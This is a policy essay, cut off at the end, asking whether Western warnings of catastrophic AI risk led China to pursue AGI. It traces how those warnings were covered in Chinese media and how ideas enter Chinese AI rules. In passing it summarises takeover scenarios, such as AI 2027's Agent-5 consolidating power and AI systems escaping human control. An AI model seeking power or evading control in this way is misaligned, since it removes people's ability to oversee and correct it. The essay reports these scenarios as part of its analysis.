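# Did Warnings About Catastrophic AI Risk Alert China to the Strategic Value of AGI?

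## What does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For more than a decade, philosophers and computer scientists, and later the heads of AI companies, have publicly warned that such systems could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want governments and companies to slow the technology down, regulate it or make it safe. Some critics think these warnings backfire, because a government that learns AGI could end or rule the world also learns that it is worth getting before anyone else does. These critics mostly have China's government in mind.

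### The terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter here because a state would not race to build just any capable AI system. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research organisation, reported on a meeting of experts who thought that definitions based on test scores were a poor guide to strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate a substantial part of research and development, work on its own over long periods, or affect military outcomes. A defence ministry would want AGI in that sense, but would have much less reason to want a system that only does well on tests.

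Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in almost every field. Whether anyone can build it soon is disputed. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called claims of its imminent arrival "speculative and technically disputed". The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" into the AI debate, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The critics' case depends on this idea, because if AGI gives such an advantage, coming second could mean permanent subordination.

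The standard Chinese phrase for AGI, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), is also used for "general-purpose AI", the more modest idea of a system with many uses, such as a chatbot that can translate, write code and answer questions. Readers often cannot tell from the phrase alone which meaning an official intended.

Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "general purpose AI" in translating Yuan (2025), *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, explaining that Chinese writers who use the phrase usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, also at CSET, take the opposite view. In *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they told Kuo that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and often put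 "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase. Their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI. By their account, the researcher Pei Wang proposed 通用人工智能 for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI.

Yuan's article suggests that no general rule will settle individual cases. It reports an interview in which Song-Chun Zhu, who heads an AI institute at Peking University, said that 通用人工智能 must be able to complete an unlimited range of tasks, find tasks for itself, and act on values instead of responding passively to data. He was describing much more than a versatile chatbot, although the translators used the modest English name.

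The same uncertainty applies to statements from the top of the Communist Party. On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's 24-member leadership body, called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能. *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, described this as apparently the first use of "AGI" in a statement attributed to Xi Jinping. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence" and noted that the state-run *Economic Daily* explained it as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That explanation does not require human-level ability or the power to dominate rivals. The Politburo may therefore have endorsed the goal that Western warnings describe, or it may only have endorsed better chatbots.

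### The best-known warnings

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far beyond human intelligence might pursue goals at odds with human survival, that its makers might be unable to stop it, and that the first project to build one could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He meant this as a reason for caution, but a strategist could also read it as a reason to build such a machine first.

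The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, is much weaker evidence for the critics. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The dangers they named were propaganda, lost jobs, "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. They complained of a race between laboratories. They did not mention China or any advantage that a state might gain, though their references include Bostrom's book. The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, offers the letter in English, French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese, but not in Chinese.

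Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that leading scientists and executives wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and AI professors from Chinese universities. The warning does not mention strategic advantage either. In the press release, however, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, compared the moment to the time before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing what was coming. Critics can fairly point to this comparison, because the bomb is the standard example of a weapon that other powers wanted as soon as one had it.

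All three texts are risk warnings, meaning public claims that advanced AI could cause catastrophe, made to get it slowed, regulated or made safe. Racing talk, the claim that one country must reach AGI before another, is different, but some authors combine the two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* both that superintelligence is dangerous and that America must get there first. The Future of Life Institute quotes his prediction that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". A Chinese official who read only Aschenbrenner would have seen the argument for racing stated in its plainest form, and it would be odd to blame that on the people who asked for a pause.

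### Attention hazards

Bostrom himself had described the general danger three years before his book, in *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One type is an attention hazard, in which the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises the risk, even if the ideas are already public.

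Someone who wants to do harm has many means to choose from and must work out which would be most effective. If a country's defence experts focus their public discussion on viral attacks, they signal to an adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts are at finding their country's worst vulnerability, the more their conclusions help the adversary.

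A planning ministry faces a similar search when it divides money and talent among quantum computing, fusion, biotechnology, many kinds of AI and other fields. If famous scientists announce that one item on the ministry's list could decide the fate of the world, the choice narrows. So the critics have to show that the warnings moved AGI up the list, not that AGI was a secret or that nobody in Beijing had heard of it.

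Bostrom distinguished this from an idea hazard, where a general idea, or a demonstration that something is possible, is all the guidance a capable developer needs. Someone who built AGI and demonstrated it would create an idea hazard. A warning that someone may build AGI one day is a weaker signal than a working system because it doesn't show that AGI is possible.

Bostrom's definition also covers only true information, and critics of the warnings disagree about whether the information was true. For those who think AGI is hype, the harm would be an arms race over nothing. Others think AGI is the most important weapon in history, and they object that a rival got an earlier start on a real technology. Both groups can complain that the warnings alerted China, but evidence about the nature of AGI would support one complaint and undermine the other. Bostrom allowed in the paper that efforts to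 think about existential risk might do more harm than good, though he added that one likes to believe the balance is favourable. He also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often advertise its value, which weakens the case for silence as a remedy.

### Five steps from a warning to a faster race

Applied to China, the argument has five steps.

1. The warnings describe AGI as a source of decisive power, and not only as a danger.
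2. They reach Chinese readers with that description intact.
3. Chinese officials take the description up.
4. Chinese policy changes because of the warnings, and not because of other signals.
5. The change speeds up the race towards AGI.

The argument holds only if every step does. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the steps before it, the whole argument would have about a 17 per cent chance. These numbers are only an illustration, but a critic could have a respectable case for every step and still probably be wrong.

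Only some of the warnings describe a source of power, as the contrast between Bostrom's book and the pause letter shows. The critics can reply that any warning about a machine escaping human control implies that the machine would be powerful, so a reader can believe the claim about power and dismiss the danger. That is possible, but showing that people in Beijing read the warnings this way requires evidence from Beijing.

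There is some agreement that Chinese audiences read Western warnings about AI, even among people who disagree about whether this is good. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) found serious and mostly neutral coverage of four Western essays in mainland media. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, considers this good news because Chinese developers who know the arguments about loss of control are less likely to build advanced systems unaware of the risk. To explain how ideas travel from readers to officials, he cites Matt Sheehan's research on Chinese AI regulation, which describes academics, journalists and corporate researchers who digest foreign debates and feed them into rule-making. The same people might also tell officials about AGI's strategic value. But Sheehan's subject is regulation, and people who influence the drafting of rules may not reach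 the officials who plan industry or defence.

The claim about causes is the hardest to establish. By the spring of 2023, Chinese officials had several reasons besides the warnings to take an interest in general AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and since October 2022 US export controls had limited China's access to advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. The laboratories were also promoting their own products in terms as grand as any warning. O'Shaughnessy quotes OpenAI's statement that its future systems could have "power beyond any technology yet created". A policy that followed a warning by a few weeks could have been a response to any of these, so a critic needs an account of what Beijing would have done without the warnings.

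Even a real change of policy might not speed up the race. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* notes that the race narrative assumes China is also sprinting towards AGI, and stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether it is. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian says that anyone who asks whether China takes AGI seriously should first say what they mean by "AGI" and whom they mean by "China". A ministry, a city government and a start-up can adopt the word for different reasons. Qian's example is an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai, whose owners use the name to make fun of the hype.

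### Two routes and two strengths

The five steps describe the direct version of the argument, in which Chinese officials or their advisers read the warnings. In the indirect version, American officials read them, conclude that AGI is a prize or a threat, and respond with export controls, national projects or talk of victory. Beijing then reacts to the American response, even if nobody in China has read the warnings. O'Shaughnessy described the American half in September 2023, when he worried that belief in an imminent superintelligence could tip Washington towards more extreme restrictions on chips. The physicist Steve Hsu provides some evidence for the Chinese half, in remarks quoted by a commenter in the forum thread *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower*. After conversations with investors and technologists in Beijing, Hsu reported that American restrictions only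 produced "a coalescence of effort" there. This is one visitor's impression, and it concerns the effect of the restrictions, not whether the warnings led to them.

Critics also differ, often without noticing, in how much they blame on the warnings. The strong claim is that without the warnings, Beijing would not be pursuing AGI or would have begun many years later. The weak claim is that China would have pursued advanced AI anyway, but the warnings led it to start earlier, make the effort larger or set more ambitious goals.

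Evidence that China was interested earlier counts heavily against the strong claim. For example, CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* reports that China's 2017 national AI plan already aimed at a "first mover advantage". Bostrom's book could have had some influence on that plan, but the 2023 letters came too late. This evidence doesn't refute the weak claim, which is much harder to test because officials seldom record how much each signal influenced them.

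### Who makes the argument

The argument circulates mostly in remarks and forum posts, and often only in part. Writers on national security tend to supply its premises without drawing its conclusion. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, summarises Henry Kissinger's last book, written with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and others. They assumed that AGI would be decisive because it can out-think and out-fight human beings, and that states would therefore rush to have it first. They did not blame anyone for saying so, but if they are right, anyone who persuades a government that AGI is near has given it a reason to hurry.

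The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, has used the same reasoning against Aschenbrenner. It argues that if a superpower believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage, the result will be hugely destabilising, and China or Russia may strike first. The institute thus accepts that claims about AGI's power can influence how states act, but it objects to the promise that one side will win.

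Opponents of AI regulation more often argue that safety rules would slow American companies and hand the lead to China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* replies to this objection. The alerting argument is instead about how talk of AI risk affects China's ambitions, and a person can accept either claim without the other. O'Shaughnessy criticised proposals to license the training of advanced models, but he hardly counts as an opponent of regulation, because he wanted regulators to deal with disinformation and inequality. A columnist makes the milder complaint in the Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk* that experts at conference after conference agree on the dangers, and then their countries go back to competing.

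The most pointed statements come from people inside the AI safety community. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote "we contributed to this" and called the community "totally careless and self aggrandizing". The commenter noted that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, but added that the background work was older. The commenter was admitting to the indirect version of the argument, without much supporting evidence. Another commenter said there was very little evidence of China racing to AGI.

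Sourbut (2023), in *Careless talk on US-China AI competition?*, had raised a related worry the year before. He had written to the Center for AI Safety to object to loose statements in its newsletter about what "China" was doing to keep its access to chips. He argued that such writing hides some truths, stresses others and supports a conflict-oriented mindset. He was concerned with how safety advocates wrote about a rival, not with their claims about the power of AGI.

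The essayist Gwern, in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, comes closer to the idea that one side's conduct alerts the other. He argues that if America races to AGI and wins, other countries will start racing too, because they will know that it can be done and have a growing idea of how. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* discusses a similar reaction, in which an American effort to build AI that confers a decisive strategic advantage prompts China to start its own project or, in the extreme case, to attack first. In both, other countries react to an American project, whereas a warning would have to provoke that reaction with words alone.

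### The argument at its strongest

A careful critic would defend the weak claim, allow for both routes, and explain why the warnings should have counted for more than the many other things Beijing was hearing about AI. The best explanation is that the warnings were more credible. Officials discount a company's boasts about its product, but they have less reason to discount the head of that company when he says the product might kill everyone, or a scientist of Hinton's standing when he agrees. On this view, a government could learn something from the extinction statement that it could not learn from an advertisement, because the signatories seemed to be speaking against their own interest.

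The critic must also explain why the danger did not deter Beijing from pursuing AGI. One answer is that a government may trust itself, but not the Americans, to control AGI. Another is that the danger can be a reason to hurry, if officials believe that someone will build AGI regardless and that they would be safer having it than facing a rival that does. Neither answer requires Chinese leaders to be reckless or to have misunderstood the warnings.

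The reasoning is coherent, but an official who believes Hinton about the power of AGI because he is a serious scientist has the same reason to believe him about the loss of control. The official may respond with more money for general AI, tighter safety rules, or both. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and, in the same sentence, to preventing risks.

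## Do Western warnings reach Chinese readers, and in what form?

Western warnings about AI reached Chinese executives years before ChatGPT, and they now reach a large Chinese public within a day or two. Editors usually keep the passages about AGI's power and danger but often drop those that name China as the adversary. The two kinds of passage give a government different reasons to race.

### Before ChatGPT

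In March 2015 Bill Gates and Elon Musk sat on a breakfast panel with Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, at the Boao Forum, a yearly conference for politicians and business leaders on the island of Hainan. In *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, Liu (2015) reported for the state-owned China Daily that Musk compared AI to weapons, whose energy is easy to release but hard to control, and that Gates agreed and mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, noted that Gates would "highly recommend" the book. The institute also quoted Musk comparing AI to nuclear research, eight years before Hendrycks made a similar comparison when he announced the extinction statement.

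Li heard the warning directly, but he already had ambitions for AI. *Bill Gates tells China to learn from Japan's mistakes* (Wan, 2015) reported that earlier the same month Li had proposed a state-led AI project called "China Brain". He wanted the government, and the People's Liberation Army in particular, to help make the country a world leader. Li also heard encouragement to develop AI at the breakfast where he heard the warning. Gates praised China for funding more basic research and advised it not to copy a 1982 Japanese computing project that had committed itself to very specific goals.

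Chinese readers could also find the ideas in books. Bostrom's book has been translated into Chinese, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Yang (2016), in *Chinese edition of Technological Singularity comes at right time*, reported that China Citic Press had published a mainland edition of a book by Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics in London. Shanahan describes how a machine with human-level intelligence might improve itself until it surpassed people, with possible benefits and threats. Yang wrote that China's technology industry was already "hotly" discussing such concepts.

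At least one prominent Chinese thinker took up the subject himself, well before the letters of 2023. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who regarded superintelligence as an existential risk. Zhao wanted energy so plentiful that people and machines would not have to compete for it, and a device that would destroy any AI system that tried to modify its own programming. He also proposed a new political order for the whole world, based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". In Ding's summary, at least, Zhao did not treat superintelligence as something for China to win.

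### The pause letter in China

The Future of Life Institute did not offer its pause letter in Chinese, but the letter reached China within days. South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported that a group of specialists in mainland China and Hong Kong supported it, while some practitioners accused the signatories of sowing fear. On 3 April China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) described the letter and noted that leading Chinese technology companies did not want a pause. In May a governance institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing published *Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused* (2023). Russell, a British computer scientist who signed the letter, sits on the institute's academic committee.

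*Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, gives some evidence of how people responded to the letter. Researchers in Beijing collected 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire by 4 April, more than three weeks before the Politburo's statement on 通用人工智能. About 27 per cent supported the proposed pause, and nearly 6 per cent more wanted to pause all research on large models. Some 31 per cent opposed a pause and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. Among respondents who worked on large models, 46 per cent opposed a pause, but 81 per cent wanted compulsory ethics and safety rules for every large model used in social services.

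The written comments are more relevant to the critics' argument. Supporters of a pause worried about losing control of AI, misuse, unemployment and the destruction of the world. Opponents wrote that the benefits outweighed the harms, that development and regulation could go together, or that nobody would really stop. Some thought the technology overrated and wrote that the state should not favour large models in its investment. Only 0.15 per cent of respondents, about one person, mentioned competition between nations, and that comment described it as a danger. The researchers reported no comment saying that China should build AGI because foreigners thought it so powerful.

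I would not infer much from that silence. The respondents chose to take part, the questions were about regulation and not strategy, and the researchers summarised the comments instead of publishing them all. A planner who saw a strategic opening might not have mentioned it in an online survey. Still, these people were responding to a risk warning that did not mention national rivalry, and their comments were overwhelmingly about safety, usefulness and whether a pause was practical.

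Support for a pause seems to have been lower in China than in America. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* found students at elite Chinese universities less keen on a pause than the American adults polled by the research group Rethink Priorities, of whom 51 per cent supported one and 25 per cent opposed it.

### Four essays and 61 articles

The fullest evidence on Chinese coverage concerns more recent texts. Duff, during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, collected 61 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays. All four essays predict superintelligence within the next few years, but they draw different conclusions:

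- In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argues that America should keep its dominance through an AI Manhattan Project.
- In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter each other from developing superintelligence.
- In *AI 2027* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which America and China race to superintelligence.
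- In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out the main risks of "powerful AI" and how to defend against them.

| Essay | Chinese articles | Likely total readership | Articles mentioning US-China competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | Hundreds of thousands | Not given |
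| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 60% |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | Over 20 | Over 1 million | 18% |
| All four | 61 | Not given | 43% |

Duff thinks the higher counts for the later essays reflect growing Chinese interest, perhaps partly because of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Some of the interest had little to do with strategy. Aschenbrenner's essay, for example, got a second wave of coverage about a year after it came out, when Chinese writers noticed his hedge fund's returns.

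Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. The most viewed came from AI Era and Synced, two accounts on the messaging app WeChat with millions of followers each. The busiest discussions were on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. Official outlets covered the warnings much less. The Paper, which Duff classes as state media, covered *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Duff found no other state-affiliated coverage.

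By his count, 85 per cent of the sources (about 52) were neutral, meaning they took no position on the essays' claims. A neutral summary can still convey the drama of the original. The day after Amodei published, AI Era told its readers that he expected humanity to gain "powers beyond imagination", and that this power was also a sword of Damocles. It called him "gentle and elegant", though he is a prominent supporter of chip controls and had described the Communist Party as a grave threat. Critics can cite this coverage as evidence that the claim about AGI's power reaches Chinese readers.

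The numbers are less useful for identifying who was reading. One person may open five articles about the same essay, and a student's view counts the same as that of someone who drafts policy. Duff studied only public media, so officials could have read much more of this material than he found, or none of it. All four essays appeared after April 2023, so they cannot explain the Politburo's interest in 通用人工智能 that month, though they may have affected Chinese thinking since then.

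### What the editors remove

Duff says competition between America and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of his sources mentioned it, almost always in passing. By his figures, roughly half of the articles about *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* must have mentioned it, so coverage of Amodei's essay mentioned it unusually rarely.

Some writers made Amodei's warnings about the Chinese government less specific. One article spoke of people misusing AI to seize power, without saying that Amodei had the Chinese government in mind. A headhunting firm translated his essay and replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a large financial news provider, published a nearly complete translation that left out the paragraph singling out the Party as a threat but kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might misuse AI.

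*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an earlier study from April 2025 by two people writing as jeanne_ and eeeee, shows in more detail how this happened to a single text. It covers nine Chinese-language items about *AI 2027*, nearly all from the first few days after its release: a mainstream news article, a Zhihu thread, two videos and five blog posts. The two writers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an automated research tool to find more.

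The news article, by AI Era, also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn people into "NPCs", the background characters of a video game. In its timeline, AGI arrives in July 2027, and by December a system called Agent-5 is consolidating power and humans have a few months of control left. The timeline left out the original scenario's Chinese company, DeepCent, the Chinese spies who steal an American model, and the Chinese government starting to take AGI seriously in 2026.

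Bloggers and video-makers varied more in how they presented the scenario. One blogger retold it faithfully, including the theft and the danger to Taiwan, but presented it as science fiction, and only 24 people had viewed the post at the time of the study. Another, who may not live in China, discussed Chinese espionage at length but called China by a nickname, "East Big". On Bilibili, a video site, someone posted 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's writers. The missing parts included the chapter on the race with China and the chapter on misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, so the discussion of danger is sometimes left out too.

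By my count, five of the nine dealt with the rivalry at least briefly, close to the 60 per cent that Duff later found for the same scenario. This agreement deserves limited weight, because nine is a tiny sample and the items were not independent. Several described the 71-page report as 76 pages long, an error probably copied from one item to another.

### Who makes the cuts?

The nine-item study proposed using censorship as a signal of how seriously Beijing takes AGI. It noted that readers in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, although the scenario includes a coup against the Party. If AGI became a national security priority, the study argued, the authorities would block foreign forecasts more consistently, especially those that show China in a race. They would also impose a more uniform line on domestic discussion and begin to issue official messages about China's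 own capabilities and ambitions. The absence of these measures in April 2025 might mean that AGI was not yet a priority.

The cuts are a useful signal only if the state makes them. The study treats self-censorship as the more likely explanation, with writers removing anything that might make them lose their accounts, but it could not rule out an instruction from above. Duff agrees that individual contributors or editors probably made most of the cuts, because the originals remain accessible and some articles discuss China openly. He adds that readers of technology news may prefer technology to geopolitics.

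That last explanation may account for short summaries, but not for the Wall Street News translation. An editor worried about boring readers would not publish almost the entire essay and cut one paragraph about the Party. Political caution also better explains why Amodei's essay lost more than *AI 2027* did. Much of what Amodei wrote about China was an accusation against the Party, whereas a writer can describe the race between two companies in *AI 2027* without repeating one.

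Officials may also play a part that neither study could detect. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* suggested that because the government promotes AI as an economic engine, it may also be silencing pessimists. Censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media compared taxi drivers' fears for their jobs to the Luddite movement. These examples concern everyday harms, not superintelligence, but they weaken the proposed signal, since tighter control over gloomy AI forecasts could mean that Beijing had come to see AGI as a weapon, or only that it wanted to protect sales of self-driving cars.

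An editor who cuts a sentence about the Party is also following a rule that applies to every subject, and he would probably have made the same cut in an essay about vaccines. The cut shows what he thinks is dangerous to print.

### Which passages would make a state race?

In AI Era's version of *AI 2027*, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, but no country does. A planner who read only that article would learn that AGI may come soon, may be extremely powerful and may escape human control. In the critics' view, the passages on AGI's power should be enough to alert China to its strategic value, but the planner would still have to infer that a rival might get AGI first.

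He could do so easily, because he had been able to see from American export controls since 2022 that Washington regarded AI as a field of rivalry. He could also read the originals, which are still accessible. The writers in the nine-item study mostly seem to have worked from the English text, and a specialist who advises a ministry could do the same. The cuts therefore change what the general public reads much more than what an interested expert can find out, and they do not rule out that the warnings helped alert China to AGI's strategic value.

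Even so, I think the passages that name China are more likely to provoke a state, because they add a threat to the promise of power. Beijing can learn from them that Americans expect to use a lead in AI against it, or at least want to keep it behind. The reactions on Zhihu fit this view. Users there discussed *AI 2027* without the editors' cuts, in a thread with more than 155,000 views, and many objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist. Some said their government should be more hawkish towards America. Others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction, or suspected that it was written to influence American policy. These are anonymous comments, not policy, but the anger in them was about America rather than AI.

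A similar contrast has since appeared in state media. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, by a commentator from the Party newspaper People's Daily. An open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence had prompted the interview. Zeng's warning was as grave as most Western ones but named no national enemy. He said that small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe, and he wanted to keep AI from becoming an arms race.

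In September Amodei published a new essay that called for slower AI development and tighter American controls on China. This time the passages about China reached readers, because state media attacked them. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* reported that China Daily called the proposal self-serving and described Sam Altman and Elon Musk's support for it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. According to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*, the state-backed Global Times said the essay's real purpose was to curb China's AI development. Four months earlier Duff had seen no coherent state-led narrative about transformative AI. These editorials look like the beginning of one, although they deal with American motives and contain little about what China should build.

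The comparison is imperfect because Zeng is a Chinese scientist, Amodei runs an American company, and the September editorials appeared shortly before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. But the same newspaper that sympathetically published a warning of catastrophe in February condemned one that came with chip controls.

A reader who understands both AGI's potential power and the rivalry over it may still not want to race for it. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di describes the American pursuit of superintelligence as a quest for divine enlightenment by people who fear that China will get there first. He considers the pursuit speculative and expects America's AI bubble to burst. He does want Beijing to compete, but by using subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

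## Is there evidence that they reached Chinese officials?

Duff could count views on WeChat, but there is no public record of what Chinese officials read. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment partly overcame this problem by breaking finished Chinese AI rules into their separate requirements and tracing each one back towards the people who first proposed it. His research shows how ideas from foreign writing can enter Chinese policy, and it offers a standard for judging the much thinner evidence on AGI.

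### How a foreign idea enters a Chinese rule

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes policymaking as a funnel with four layers. A change in the real world, such as a new technology or a scandal, creates a problem. Xi Jinping's priorities and Party ideology then determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists debate how to address it in what Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". Finally, ministries and Party bodies write the rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

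Xi set a general goal in 2018, when he said that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but Sheehan found no sign that he directed the details. A foreign idea can therefore influence a Chinese rule without reaching Xi, as long as it reaches the people the ministries consult.

The best-documented example concerns deepfakes, the realistic fake images and sounds that people make with AI. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China’s AI Regulations*, followed the subject from an American internet forum to a binding Chinese regulation:

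1. **Late 2017.** A Reddit user put the faces of famous women into pornographic films. His username gave English the word "deepfake".
2. **August 2018.** *Science and Technology Daily* ran the first article on deepfakes in Chinese state media. The subject was an American military research project to identify fake videos.
3. **February 2019.** Someone calling himself "Face Change Bro" swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from a 1994 Chinese television series. The clip went viral, and within two days he had removed it and apologised. *Beijing Youth Daily* covered the affair and cited a Carnegie Endowment video on how countries should tackle deepfakes. Almost all the early state-media articles cited American research.
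4. **2019.** Legislators added a ban on such forgeries to the civil code after "some ministries" raised the problem. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had an industry alliance set up a committee to study deepfakes and recommendation algorithms. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, led it.
5. **May 2020.** Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, published a report through its policy institute. The institute argued that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology, proposed the term "deep synthesis" instead, and reviewed American and European bills.
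6. **December 2020 to November 2022.** The Party's Central Committee listed deepfakes among the subjects that needed new rules. The regulator published a draft in January 2022 and the final regulation that November, both using Tencent's term.

The final regulation came more than four years after the first state-media article. American researchers gave Chinese journalists and analysts a description of the problem and some possible remedies, but the pressure to act came from inside China. Its sources were the viral clip, a popular face-swapping app that followed it, and the Party's long-standing wish to control what people see online.

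If AGI followed the same pattern, Western warnings would have affected how officials understood it, and some event would have made them act. According to Sheehan, the event that led the regulator to draft rules on chatbots in April 2023 was the leap in language models that ChatGPT demonstrated.

Advisers have influence in this system because the regulator knows much more about censorship than about machine learning. It may consult over a hundred experts on a single regulation, and it asks some of them to draft parts of the text. China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also commits in its *AI Safety Governance Framework* to keep updating its control measures and to invite "all stakeholders" to refine them. An adviser who had read Bostrom or Hinton would have had many opportunities to tell officials about their warnings.

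It is less clear whether the same advisers could have carried a message about AGI's strategic value, because Sheehan studied regulation, not industrial or defence policy. He also thought debate about AI rules was unusually open because the subject was new and technical, whereas the bounds of debate on politically sensitive matters such as Taiwan are extremely narrow. AGI as a source of national power would probably be a more sensitive subject than food-delivery apps.

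Still, some institutions work on both regulating and promoting AI. CAICT's parent ministry oversees industry, and the Ministry of Science and Technology helped shape the 2017 national AI plan before it set up a committee on AI ethics. An argument about the dangers of AGI could therefore have reached a ministry that also promotes AI research.

### What would count as evidence?

Sheehan's cases also show how different kinds of evidence compare. The table sorts them into four grades, from weakest to strongest.

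| Grade | What it requires | Example from China's AI rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available | Officials or their advisers could have read the text | American research on deepfakes, which state newspapers reported |
| Cited by an adviser | Someone whom officials consult refers to it | An expert told the regulator about New York City's directory of algorithms |
| Echoed in an official document | Its wording or ideas turn up in an official text | Tencent's term "deep synthesis" became the name of a regulation |
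| Credited with a decision | People involved say that it led to the decision | Drafting advisers said that a magazine exposé led to protections for delivery workers |

The New York example shows that a citation can prove little about influence. China's algorithm registry, a database in which companies must file details of their algorithms, has much in common with the New York directory, and an expert had mentioned the directory while the regulator was consulting on the rules. Sheehan still says only that American influence is possible. The Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang had proposed an algorithm registry in 2016, and the state already kept other registers, including ones for construction projects and blockchains.

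Shared wording can also be misleading evidence of influence. The term "deep synthesis" had never appeared in Chinese state media before Tencent's report, so its origin is fairly certain, but Sheehan could not find out how it got into the draft. Tencent may have lobbied for it, or officials may have picked up a term already in circulation.

Sheehan had better evidence in the case of delivery workers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two delivery companies pushed riders to run red lights, and how some riders died as a result. The article went viral, and within a year the regulator's draft rules included protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article was the reason. Evidence this strong can therefore be obtained in China, at least when the subject is not secret and the advisers are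 willing to talk.

### Scientists who brief leaders

The scientist with the most direct access to the top leadership was Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University. In October 2018 he lectured the Politburo on AI at the study session where Xi, who chaired it, made his remark about controllable AI. A paper Gao co-wrote three years later shows his team knew the Western literature on AGI risk.

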